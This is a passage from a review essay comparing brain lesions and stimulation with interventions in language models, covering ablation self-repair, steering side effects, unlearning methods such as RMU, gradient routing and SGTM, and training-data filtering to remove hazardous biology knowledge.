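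Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model more than made up for the missing head, and the correct token's score rose.

Some of this recovery comes from rescaling. Before computing the scores, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), with length 10, and its first entry supports the right answer. The answer gets 6/10 = 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (1, 0) leaves (5, 8), with length 9.43. The answer would get 0.5 with the old divisor but gets 0.53 with the new one, so 30% of the loss is recovered without any other component changing its output. Rushing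 and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

It is puzzling that a model has backups for damage that never occurs in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that they come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda favour another explanation, in which each layer refines a provisional answer held in the model's current state. If an early head fails to copy the name, the name is still missing from that state when a later head reads it, so the later head copies it. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names too, which supports this explanation. But induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair, so the explanation probably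 doesn't cover every kind of head.

### A lifted opposition

A model can also keep giving the right answer because removing one component stops another from suppressing that answer. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Someone who expected it to fall by 1 would conclude that the model had repaired 70% of the damage, although no other component took over the head's function.

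In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), the researchers argue that this is what self-repair generally is. They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied their signal gradually:

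activation = midpoint + (λ/2) × (normal value − value for the opposite statement).

At λ = 1 the neuron behaves normally, at λ = 0 it does not distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 its signal is reversed. Deletion can mislead because it may reverse a neuron's signal instead of removing it. If a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 0 for the matching false one, setting it to 0 on the true statement has the same effect as λ = −1.

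Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. They fitted a straight line:

contribution = *b* + γλ.

If γ is negative, the direction contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and the researchers call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it contributes less, and they call it a relay. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 directions, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variance in contributions at two strengths in between, depending on the model.

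The researchers conclude that the counterweights were active all along, because a component that switched on only after the core failed would give a flat line followed by a jump. For example, according to the fitted line for one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the neuron lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 1.9 in the intact model, summed over the true and false statements. With the core's signal removed, it still lowered the margin, but only by 0.4, a gain of 1.5 for the correct verdict.

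But the slope alone can't establish this for all 52 counterweights. With *b* = 1 and γ = −1, a component would contribute nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. It would be a spare that takes over gradually, but the definition would still count it as a counterweight. The two cases differ in whether the component opposed the answer before the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues report that some of the directions opposed the answer beforehand, while others had no measurable effect. They also acknowledge that a gentle curve fits the intermediate points better than a straight line.

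The same difficulty arises in GPT-2 small, where the researchers could test ten later heads by varying two of the name movers. Seven had reliable negative slopes, including five of the backups. The steepest by far, −0.89, belonged to a head known for suppressing whichever name the model is about to predict, while the five backups had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Yet Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group supported the right name even in the intact model, and more so after the ablation. Their measure covers only a head's direct contribution to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues also count its effects through later components, so the results don't strictly conflict. But they give little reason to think that the backups were merely opposing the right name less.

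### How much of self-repair is backup?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found both mechanisms in one model. They ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model made up 0.97 points of the lost margin. Heads that normally suppress the name supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less. The contributions of all other heads and neurons rose by a net 0.51, and rescaling supplied most or all of the rest. Some of the 0.51 could also be reduced opposition, because it includes any neuron that lowered the answer's score less after the ablation than before.

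They then tested the Pythia models, which differ in size but share the same training data. They removed a similar amount of direct support for the right name from each model and repeated the test with certain heads held at their normal outputs. The table shows how much the margin fell.

| Model (weights) | Support removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressing heads held |
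|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model recovered completely, mostly because its suppressing heads became less active. These heads can restore only about as much of the margin as they had been suppressing, which was equal to 25% of its final value in the smallest model and 5% in the largest. The largest model's backups still helped, since freezing them made the loss worse, but its final margin lacked about two thirds of the removed support. Experiments on small models may therefore overstate how well larger ones withstand damage, although this was a single task and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

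Only part of self-repair is therefore comparable to degeneracy in the brain, which requires another component that can produce the function. The backup heads come close to this, as the frontal eye field does for a monkey without a superior colliculus. A suppressing head that starts to suppress the answer less does not produce it. The answer survives because other components were already supporting it more strongly than the output showed.

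### Four reasons a function can persist or return

A function may also survive because the intervention missed part of what supported it, or it may return because the system relearns it. The table lists a test for each explanation.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| A second route | Disabling the other route too stops the function, and does more harm than the two separate losses added together |
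| A lifted opposition | Disabling the opposing component in the intact system strengthens the function |
| An incompletely erased trace | The function returns faster than a comparable learner could acquire it, or includes details that were not in the new training |
| New learning | The function returns only with training, about as fast as a comparable learner would acquire it |

In GPT-2 small, disrupting a component while the rest of the model is intact works well as a test of whether that component opposes the function. When Wang and colleagues disrupted the direct output of two heads that lower the score of the right name, that name's lead over the wrong one increased. Disrupting an idle spare would have left the lead unchanged. Testing for a second route by removing two components requires more care, because the removals can also damage something else that both affect, as the experiments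 on the amygdala and hippocampus show.

Timing can rule out some explanations. A model whose weights are fixed can't learn from one run to the next, so learning can't explain any answer it still gives immediately after an intervention. In a patient or an animal, recovery over several days could come from practice, from a second route that needs time to take over, or from a disturbed region stabilizing, as HVC did in the songbirds.

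Incomplete removal is common in surgery. Bell and Bultitude note that a postmortem examination of H.M.'s brain found that parts of his hippocampus and amygdala had survived the operation. His memory did not recover, so spared tissue does not guarantee that a function will survive. But if a patient kept some memory after a similar operation, doctors would have to consider whether spared tissue explained it before concluding that another region had taken over.

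Unlearning may leave some knowledge in the model for a similar reason. RMU, Li and colleagues' method, doesn't change the weights of the later layers, so whatever those layers store may still be there. A low test score then shows only that the model doesn't produce the knowledge under the test's conditions, not that the knowledge is gone.

When knowledge returns after further training, the speed of its return helps to distinguish a surviving trace of the old knowledge from new learning. Psychologists use the same idea to study memory, because people often relearn a forgotten list faster than they first learned it, which suggests that they had kept something. For a model, the fair comparison is with one that was never trained on the removed subject but performs equally well on neighbouring ones. A model trained on a lot of general biology will probably learn virology quickly even if its training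 included none, so a fast return doesn't by itself prove that a trace remained. Researchers rarely have such a comparison for a large model because training one from scratch is expensive.

The right response depends on why the function survived. If a trace of it remains, more thorough erasure can remove the trace. If a second route also supports the function, that route has to be disabled separately, which has side effects of its own if other functions use it. If the function survived because components that opposed it did so less after the ablation, the intervener needs to find the components that were producing the answer all along. Disabling the ones that responded to the ablation could strengthen the function by removing the remaining opposition. If the system can still learn, even complete removal can't prevent it from acquiring the function again.

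## How far can the brain and network findings be compared?

The five interventions alter different things, and researchers can measure the results of some much better than others. The table lists the best-supported causes of collateral effects, but researchers still disagree about how much each contributes in deep brain stimulation.

| Intervention | What it changes | Reversible? | Main cause of collateral effects | How researchers measure them |
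|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue removal | Brain tissue | No | Loss of nearby tissue, and of tissue that other functions also use | Memory and language tests before surgery and months later |
| Deep brain stimulation | Activity of nerve cells near an electrode | The current is; damage from inserting the electrode may not be | Insertion damage, and current that reaches circuits for cognition and emotion | Tests before and after surgery, or under different settings |
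| Knowledge editing | Weights in one or a few layers | Yes, with a saved copy | Overlap between the keys of different facts | Questions about other facts, perplexity |
| Unlearning | Weights, through further training | Yes, with a saved copy | Overlap between the forget set and harmless knowledge | Multiple-choice tests, written answers, perplexity |
| Activation steering | Activations during a run | Yes | Later layers carry the added vector into other behaviours | Answers to the same prompts with and without steering |

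### Places and connections

The closest parallel between the two fields is in predicting side effects. Reich and colleagues could not tell harmful stimulator settings from harmless ones by location, but they could by estimated connections to memory regions. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity of two steering directions predicted side effects poorly, and that modelling how later layers respond to steering predicted them better.

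The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because both of the better predictions start from the location or direction itself. The location or direction therefore contains useful information, but closeness alone is a poor way to extract it.

Ong and colleagues compared several forecasts, which helps to separate what each ingredient adds. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and true rankings of side effects for a newly steered behaviour.

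| Basis of forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Readouts of the other behaviours | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Readouts plus a model of later layers | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Readouts plus the real change in later activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Side effects already measured for the most similar direction | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

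In the Gemma models, most of the improvement over similarity came from using readouts, and modelling the later layers added less. In Qwen, all of the improvement came from modelling the later layers. The last row shows that similar directions tend to have similar side effects, but similarity fails to predict whether steering one behaviour will change another.

The evidence from brains has its own problem. Researchers began studying the connections of damaged areas partly because damage in different places can cause the same symptom. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* gives the example of amnesia after damage outside the hippocampus. In lesion network mapping, researchers use a standard map of connections in healthy brains to find what each patient's lesion connects to, then combine the results across patients with the same symptom. Reich and colleagues took their memory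 region from such a study. They also found that their own network map for cognitive decline resembled the earlier one for amnesia, with a correlation of 0.66.

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) challenged this method in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. According to The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, their mathematical analysis suggested that the maps for any condition would eventually converge on nearly the same network. Averaging could cause this. If a disorder's lesions are spread across the brain, their average connections will be close to the whole-brain average, in which the best-connected regions stand out whatever the disorder. Siddiqi, who co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, had the same worry early on but became convinced that the results were real.

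Reich and colleagues' study is partly protected from this criticism. They compared two settings in each patient, so any connections common to both cancel out. They also recalculated the resemblance between the maps 10,000 times, randomly swapping which settings counted as harmful, and rarely got a match as close as the real one (p = 0.017). All the calculations used the same standard map, so that map alone probably doesn't explain the resemblance. The network may still be less specific to memory than it appears.

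Even if both results hold up, they don't establish a shared law, because the two studies define "connection" differently. In the brain study, it is an undirected correlation between the resting activity of two places, averaged over 1,000 people other than the patients. In the model study, it is a prediction of later activations from earlier ones in the same model. The similarity in forecast accuracy, with correlations of 0.39 for the map of cognitive risk and 0.35 to 0.39 for steering, is a coincidence. The first figure comes from comparing 33 patients on one side effect, and the others come from ranking dozens of side effects of one intervention.

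Both sides also have exceptions. The position of the active contact helps predict hypomania in stimulated patients. In knowledge editing, the closeness of two keys determines how much an edit to one changes the output for the other within the edited layer. For unlearning, the distance between two sets of text was the best single predictor of damage.

The parallel may also arise because, in any system whose parts pass signals to one another, the effect of a change depends on what happens to the signal afterwards. Brains and transformers could share that property without having much else in common.

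### Differences that affect the comparison

A brain can reorganise for days or months after damage, whereas a model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. Brain stimulation can also have delayed side effects. Reich and colleagues point out that clinicians choose settings mainly by the effects they can see immediately. Cognitive decline may develop slowly, so clinicians can miss it for years or attribute it to the disease.

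Patients are ill before treatment, and their illness may get worse or better during a study. Surgery to implant electrodes also changes the brain before stimulation begins. *Altered Cognitive Networks Connectivity in Parkinson's Disease During the Microlesion Period* found that implantation significantly affected three brain networks associated with cognition. By contrast, a researcher who steers a model can use the unsteered model as an exact control.

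Researchers can also test models far more thoroughly than brains. Ong and colleagues scored about 128,000 answers from each model, enough to detect average changes of 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale. Reich and colleagues validated their map with one general cognitive test, which 33 patients took twice. But each model's answers are evidence about only that model, and Ong and colleagues tested just three, so the clinical study sampled many more separate systems.

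Another advantage of unlearning over surgery is that developers can optimise directly against collateral damage. At each step of training, they can calculate how changing each weight would affect the retain loss and adjust the weights to limit the harm. Surgeons can't calculate how a cut would affect each of a patient's abilities, and they can't undo it. Programming a stimulator is more like unlearning in this respect. For each high-risk patient, Reich and colleagues simulated 16 combinations of contacts to look for one with a lower predicted risk.

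A retain set protects mainly what it covers, so a test that resembles it will make the model look less damaged than it is. A naming test after brain surgery is less misleading in this way, unless the surgeon also used naming to decide where to cut.

The goals differ too. Clinicians try to relieve a symptom, such as a tremor, that the patient has no use for, and even partial relief helps. Unlearning removes a competence that useful answers may depend on. The removal may also have to withstand deliberate attempts to restore the competence, which clinicians don't face when they treat a tremor. Degeneracy often helps surgeons by protecting abilities the patient wants to keep, but it hinders developers if other components can also produce the dangerous ability.

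### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody has a complete account of which parts of a brain or language model do what, so conclusions drawn from damage to them are hard to check. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I computer. They used other researchers' simulation of all 3,510 of its main transistors, reconstructed from microscope images.

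Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They counted a game as lost if its first frame never appeared. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, for 186 only one, and for the rest none.

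No transistor is specific to a game, though by the usual reasoning some of those 186 might be called "Donkey Kong transistors". Transistors make up circuits for simple operations such as addition, which any program can use, and a game fails if it depends on an operation that no longer works. Jonas and Kording conclude that the results are weak evidence of what each transistor does and probably wouldn't generalise to other games.

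The lesions did correctly identify which of the three games would fail. Someone who wanted to stop one game and keep the other two could choose a transistor that gave the right result on all three, but disabling it might also stop a fourth game. A developer whose unlearned model passes its forget and retain tests could be in the same position. Passing those tests does not establish that the developer found the part responsible for the target, or that untested abilities are undamaged.

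The effects also depend on the kind of damage. A transistor that is stuck on sends a constant signal, which might disrupt circuits that could have coped with losing the transistor. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, point out that researchers have damaged artificial networks in many ways, including removing units, scaling weights and adding noise. Researchers have often assumed that these methods are equivalent, but they may not be.

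Jonas and Kording think lesioning the chip would tell them more if they could make it repeat a single operation, so that each test involved only one function. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that studying the chip one module at a time might eventually produce a description that would satisfy an engineer, but says nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy of modules.

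This result may not apply fully to brains, where lesions may be more informative. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the processor. Scoville and Milner's finding about the hippocampus and memory, for example, did generalise from one patient to another. The chip experiment doesn't refute such findings, but it shows that a selective deficit alone doesn't reveal what a part does.

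### Double dissociations without separate modules

Psychologists have often taken a double dissociation as evidence that the mind has a separate module for each ability. For example, of two people with a reading disorder called deep dyslexia, one read 55% of abstract words correctly but 36% of concrete ones, and the other read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced the same contrast in an artificial network with no separate components for the two kinds of word.

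Bullinaria describes the network's design in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The network learned 40 words, mapping each word's letters to its meaning and the meaning to its pronunciation. Each of 98 units represented a feature of meaning, such as being made of wood, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. Additional "clean-up" units corrected meanings that were only partly right.

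Removing connections on the way from letters to meaning harmed abstract words more, while removing connections to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that clean-up helped concrete words more because they had more features. If the network has already activated the features "living", "runs" and "mammal" for a word, it can often fill in a missing feature from those. An abstract word has only a few features from which to fill in a missing one, so it depends more on the direct route from its letters.

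These were average results. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, note that random damage at either site could produce either deficit. Plaut found that lesions of the same size varied in their effects, and warned against relying on single patients. If damage at one site leaves performance on abstract words one standard deviation worse than on concrete words on average, and the difference is normally distributed, about 16% of lesions will have the opposite effect. A researcher who published only the two most striking cases could make ordinary variation look like evidence of two modules. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar argument with another network.

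Bullinaria objects that small networks exaggerate such variation. In a network with 30 hidden units, one unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the sum of all contributions, some of which were negative, so removing that unit could reverse the answer. With 100 hidden units, this was rare. In large enough networks without modules, Bullinaria found only single dissociations once he allowed for confounding factors such as how often each word appeared in training. Plaut's network had only ten units in each hidden layer, so its size may explain some of the reversals at a single site.

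But Bullinaria accepts the average difference between the two sites. He thinks he and Plaut disagree mainly about whether to call the sites modules, and suggests that researchers stop using the word. The psychologist Nick Chater argues that double dissociation is not a reliable general way to discover the structure of the mind, though evidence from particular patients can still count against particular theories.

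The result is partly encouraging for someone planning an intervention, because it means that damage can affect one function more than others even when the network has no separate module for that function. But the damage to Plaut's network was selective only in degree, so someone who used such damage to remove abstract words would also lose some concrete ones.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network, which had one set of connections from letters to meanings and another among the meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set. Damage to the connections from letters usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage there were some copies in which concrete words were harmed more. Each word activated no more than four letter units, so losing a single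 connection could have a large effect, and Bullinaria's objection about small networks may apply too.

Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always impaired performance on concrete words more, although nobody had assigned those connections to concrete words. Malharin and colleagues suggest that the connections took on this role during training because concrete words shared many features, and telling them apart required additional processing.

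## Can a network be trained so that a capability comes out cleanly?

Knowledge editing and unlearning both start with a trained model, in which knowledge is stored in whichever weights happened to encode it during training. A developer who is still training the model can instead reserve some weights for a subject and delete them afterwards, or leave the subject out of the training text. In small models, both methods remove a subject more durably than unlearning does, but neither fully preserves knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

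### Reserving weights for one subject

Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss on the current text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which weights learn from which text. In its simplest form, it multiplies each gradient by a mask that depends on the text:

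new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

Training on a text updates the weights with a mask of 1 as usual and leaves those with a mask of 0 unchanged. If every weight outside a reserved group has a mask of 0 for virology text, that text can change only the reserved group.

Cloud and colleagues tried this in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "COVID", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology text (by 1.69). A little further training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. Even after the researchers also retrained the model on two hazardous documents, its loss was 0.18 above the original on hazardous biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

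*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a less disruptive version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. The previous method blocked gradients on their way back through the network, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. The table shows how they treated each kind of text.

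| Text | Part of the network in use | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All of it | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of other articles | All but the reserved weights | All but the reserved weights |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | All of it | All weights |

The first rule prevents labelled biology articles from changing any weights outside the reserved set. The second trains the network without its reserved weights, so that removing them later does little harm. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

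### What it costs to remove biology

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two ways of filtering the training text. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Every model was trained with the same amount of compute.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into compute. They fitted the curve loss = α × compute^(−β) to ordinary models of four sizes and used it to calculate how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. This percentage reduction is the penalty, and the goal is a high penalty for biology. A penalty of 38%, for example, means that an ordinary model could do as well with 62% of the compute.

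| Text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5–6% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they used the freed compute to train on more general text. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge is small, at 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures), but its penalty on neighbouring subjects is much larger. Some of that larger penalty is hard to avoid, because biology articles also help a model learn medicine, and even the weak filter had a 7% penalty.

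The researchers argue that SGTM offers the best trade-off because, at any given loss on neighbouring subjects, its model was worse at biology than the filtered models. But this compares models at different stages of training. A developer with a fixed budget would have to choose between SGTM's slightly more thorough removal of biology and the weak filter's much better knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

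A developer could also use SGTM to get two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. With the settings in the table, however, the full version was also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85% before the researchers deleted anything. Looser settings reduced that penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion was only 88%, so some of the biology had moved into weights that the restricted model keeps.

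### When the labels are wrong

Filtering works only as well as the labels, because a model learns normally from any hazardous article the filter misses. With SGTM, much of what the model learns from a missed article still goes into the reserved weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose a network's output is the sum of a reserved part and an ordinary part, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Each part's gradient is proportional to the remaining error. If the reserved part supplies 0.9 and the ordinary part supplies nothing, the ordinary part's gradient from an unlabelled article is a tenth of what it would be if the reserved part also supplied nothing.

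Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the 64-million-weight model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. The method also worsened the model's English, to roughly the level that a model trained with a 99% complete filter reached after 80% of its training.

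In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage with a related method, which gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. They trained models with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and labelled only half of the training text. After removal, their model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the model was as good as an ordinary one 85% of the way through.

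Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. An unlabelled article on virology has much more in common with ordinary biology, so more of it might leak. The Wikipedia experiment is a harder test because articles about medicine or chemistry often contain some biology. SGTM kept those articles in the training data and still removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter, which discarded them.

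### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the biology knowledge was really gone by retraining each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the ordinary model's. One of the models had been treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject.

| Method of removal | Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge |
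|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the knowledge took about two thirds of that amount after SGTM and less than a tenth after RMU.

The filtered models are similar but were never trained on biology, so they provide a baseline that researchers usually lack. The SGTM model relearned biology about as slowly as the filtered models learned it, so it probably retained little knowledge of the subject. The RMU model relearned it far faster, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still there.

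SGTM's model also started out slightly worse at general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning. When the researchers started the filtered models from earlier checkpoints, with general knowledge similar to SGTM's, SGTM and the weak filter took about the same number of steps to relearn. But SGTM's loss on biology fell faster at first, so the deletion may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

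### Does keeping subjects apart reduce side effects?

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning has side effects because of entanglement, the degree to which two subjects share structure in a network. Earlier studies tested this by changing the forget set or the unlearning method. But a forget set that is more entangled with other knowledge may also be harder to remove for other reasons, for example because the model learned it more thoroughly.

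Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, changed the model instead. They trained six models with 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia text, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They used SGTM only to vary how separate biology was from everything else in each model, so they did not delete the reserved weights afterwards.

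To check that this had worked, they averaged each model's final-layer activations over passages of text and compared the averages for biology with those for other subjects. By three measures, biology was further from the rest in models that had more SGTM training. The biggest change came between the 40% and 60% models.

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model, with the same forget and retain data. The first was RMU. The second, weighted gradient ascent, concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. The third, weight divergence regularization, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their old values. The researchers compared the side effects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

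With weighted gradient ascent, the loss on the retain set rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. RMU gave the same ratio, but its side effects on the retain set were tiny in every model, and the 20% model did as well as the most separated ones. With weight divergence regularization, the models differed by a factor of only 1.3, and the error bars overlapped.

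The results were similar for medicine, chemistry and the environment, which neither the forget set nor the retain set covered. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times less damage to the most separated models. RMU showed no clear pattern on these subjects, although they are the ones it is most likely to harm.

This is causal evidence because the researchers set the degree of separation themselves and kept the text and unlearning methods the same, so the differences in side effects must come from the models. However, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed properties other than entanglement. For instance, it is designed to concentrate biology in a few weights, which might make biology easier to unlearn regardless of how far apart the activations are.

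SGTM may also have left the most separated models with less biology to lose. Shilov and colleagues' model had a penalty of 85% on biology before deletion, and Wybitul and colleagues used much the same settings. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting loss, but a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting in a model that knew less to begin with. They also had only one model at each level of SGTM, so the odd result for the 20% model could be due to chance differences in training.

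### Facts planted in known weights

Even in a model that stores subjects separately, an unlearning method has to change the right weights. Researchers normally can't check this because they don't know where a model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by planting facts in weights they chose.

The researchers divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then continued training two existing models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text could change any weight. The task was to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three.

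To score each method, Boglioni and colleagues estimated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right groups showed more sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO (a simpler relative of NPO), scored 0.515. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given their location in the model. As in Hase and colleagues' work on knowledge editing, success did not depend on finding where the model stores a fact.

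OracleGrad, the method that was given the location, simply raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, changing only the weights that hold the facts to be forgotten. Its score of 0.915 is therefore expected. More importantly, the model forgot the addresses and remembered the other groups well, with only a moderate loss of general ability.

OracleGrad's forgetting also held up better after further training. The researchers trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, then prompted it 200 times for each forgotten address. OracleGrad's models output the fewest of these addresses. But SimNPO held up just as well for phone numbers and driver's licences, so finding the right weights did not always make a difference.

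Developers can't use OracleGrad on an ordinary model because nobody knows which weights to change. Boglioni and colleagues point out that such a model may not store a fact in any small set of weights. The planted facts are also unusually easy to separate, since a model doesn't need an invented person's email address for anything else. LACUNA therefore tests whether a method can find knowledge, but it provides little evidence about knowledge that overlaps with something useful.

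### Leaving the hazardous text out

Filtering the training text avoids having to find the knowledge inside the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They listed 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. Their weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it sent these documents to a classifier, which could restore harmless ones.

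The researchers also found that always choosing the longest answer to the WMDP biology questions would score 46%, so a model could score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore used two stricter tests. One left out questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the rest. Guessing would score about 25% on both.

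| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| MMLU | 45% | 43% | 45% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56% | 56% | 58% |

Filtering lowered the model's score to about chance on one test of hazardous knowledge and roughly halved its margin above chance on the other. General ability hardly changed. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of hazardous biology, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work in a model that would otherwise have expert knowledge.

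The effect on neighbouring subjects is also uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology because it overlaps too much with the hazardous questions. RMU damaged knowledge of virology more than of any other subject, and a filter that removes documents for mentioning viruses could well damage it too.

The word list made many mistakes of this kind. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training text. When the classifier checked these and removed only the ones it rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, the share removed fell to 0.9%. Most of what the strong filter removed was therefore probably harmless. Even the version of the filter that used the most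 compute added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous papers (305 million tokens), more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method similar to RMU. A filtered model can still use hazardous information included in the prompt.

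Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere.

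### Would it work in much larger models?

Most of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but some trends are encouraging. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues found less leakage in larger models, though their largest had only 64 million weights. Roland and colleagues tested seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, training the larger models on more text. At larger sizes, the models trained with filtering or removable modules fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on general text.

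Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for this. Much of what a small model learns from virology papers is how English works, which it can also learn from other text. A larger model has already mastered English and learns more virology from the same papers, so it loses more when it can't learn from them.

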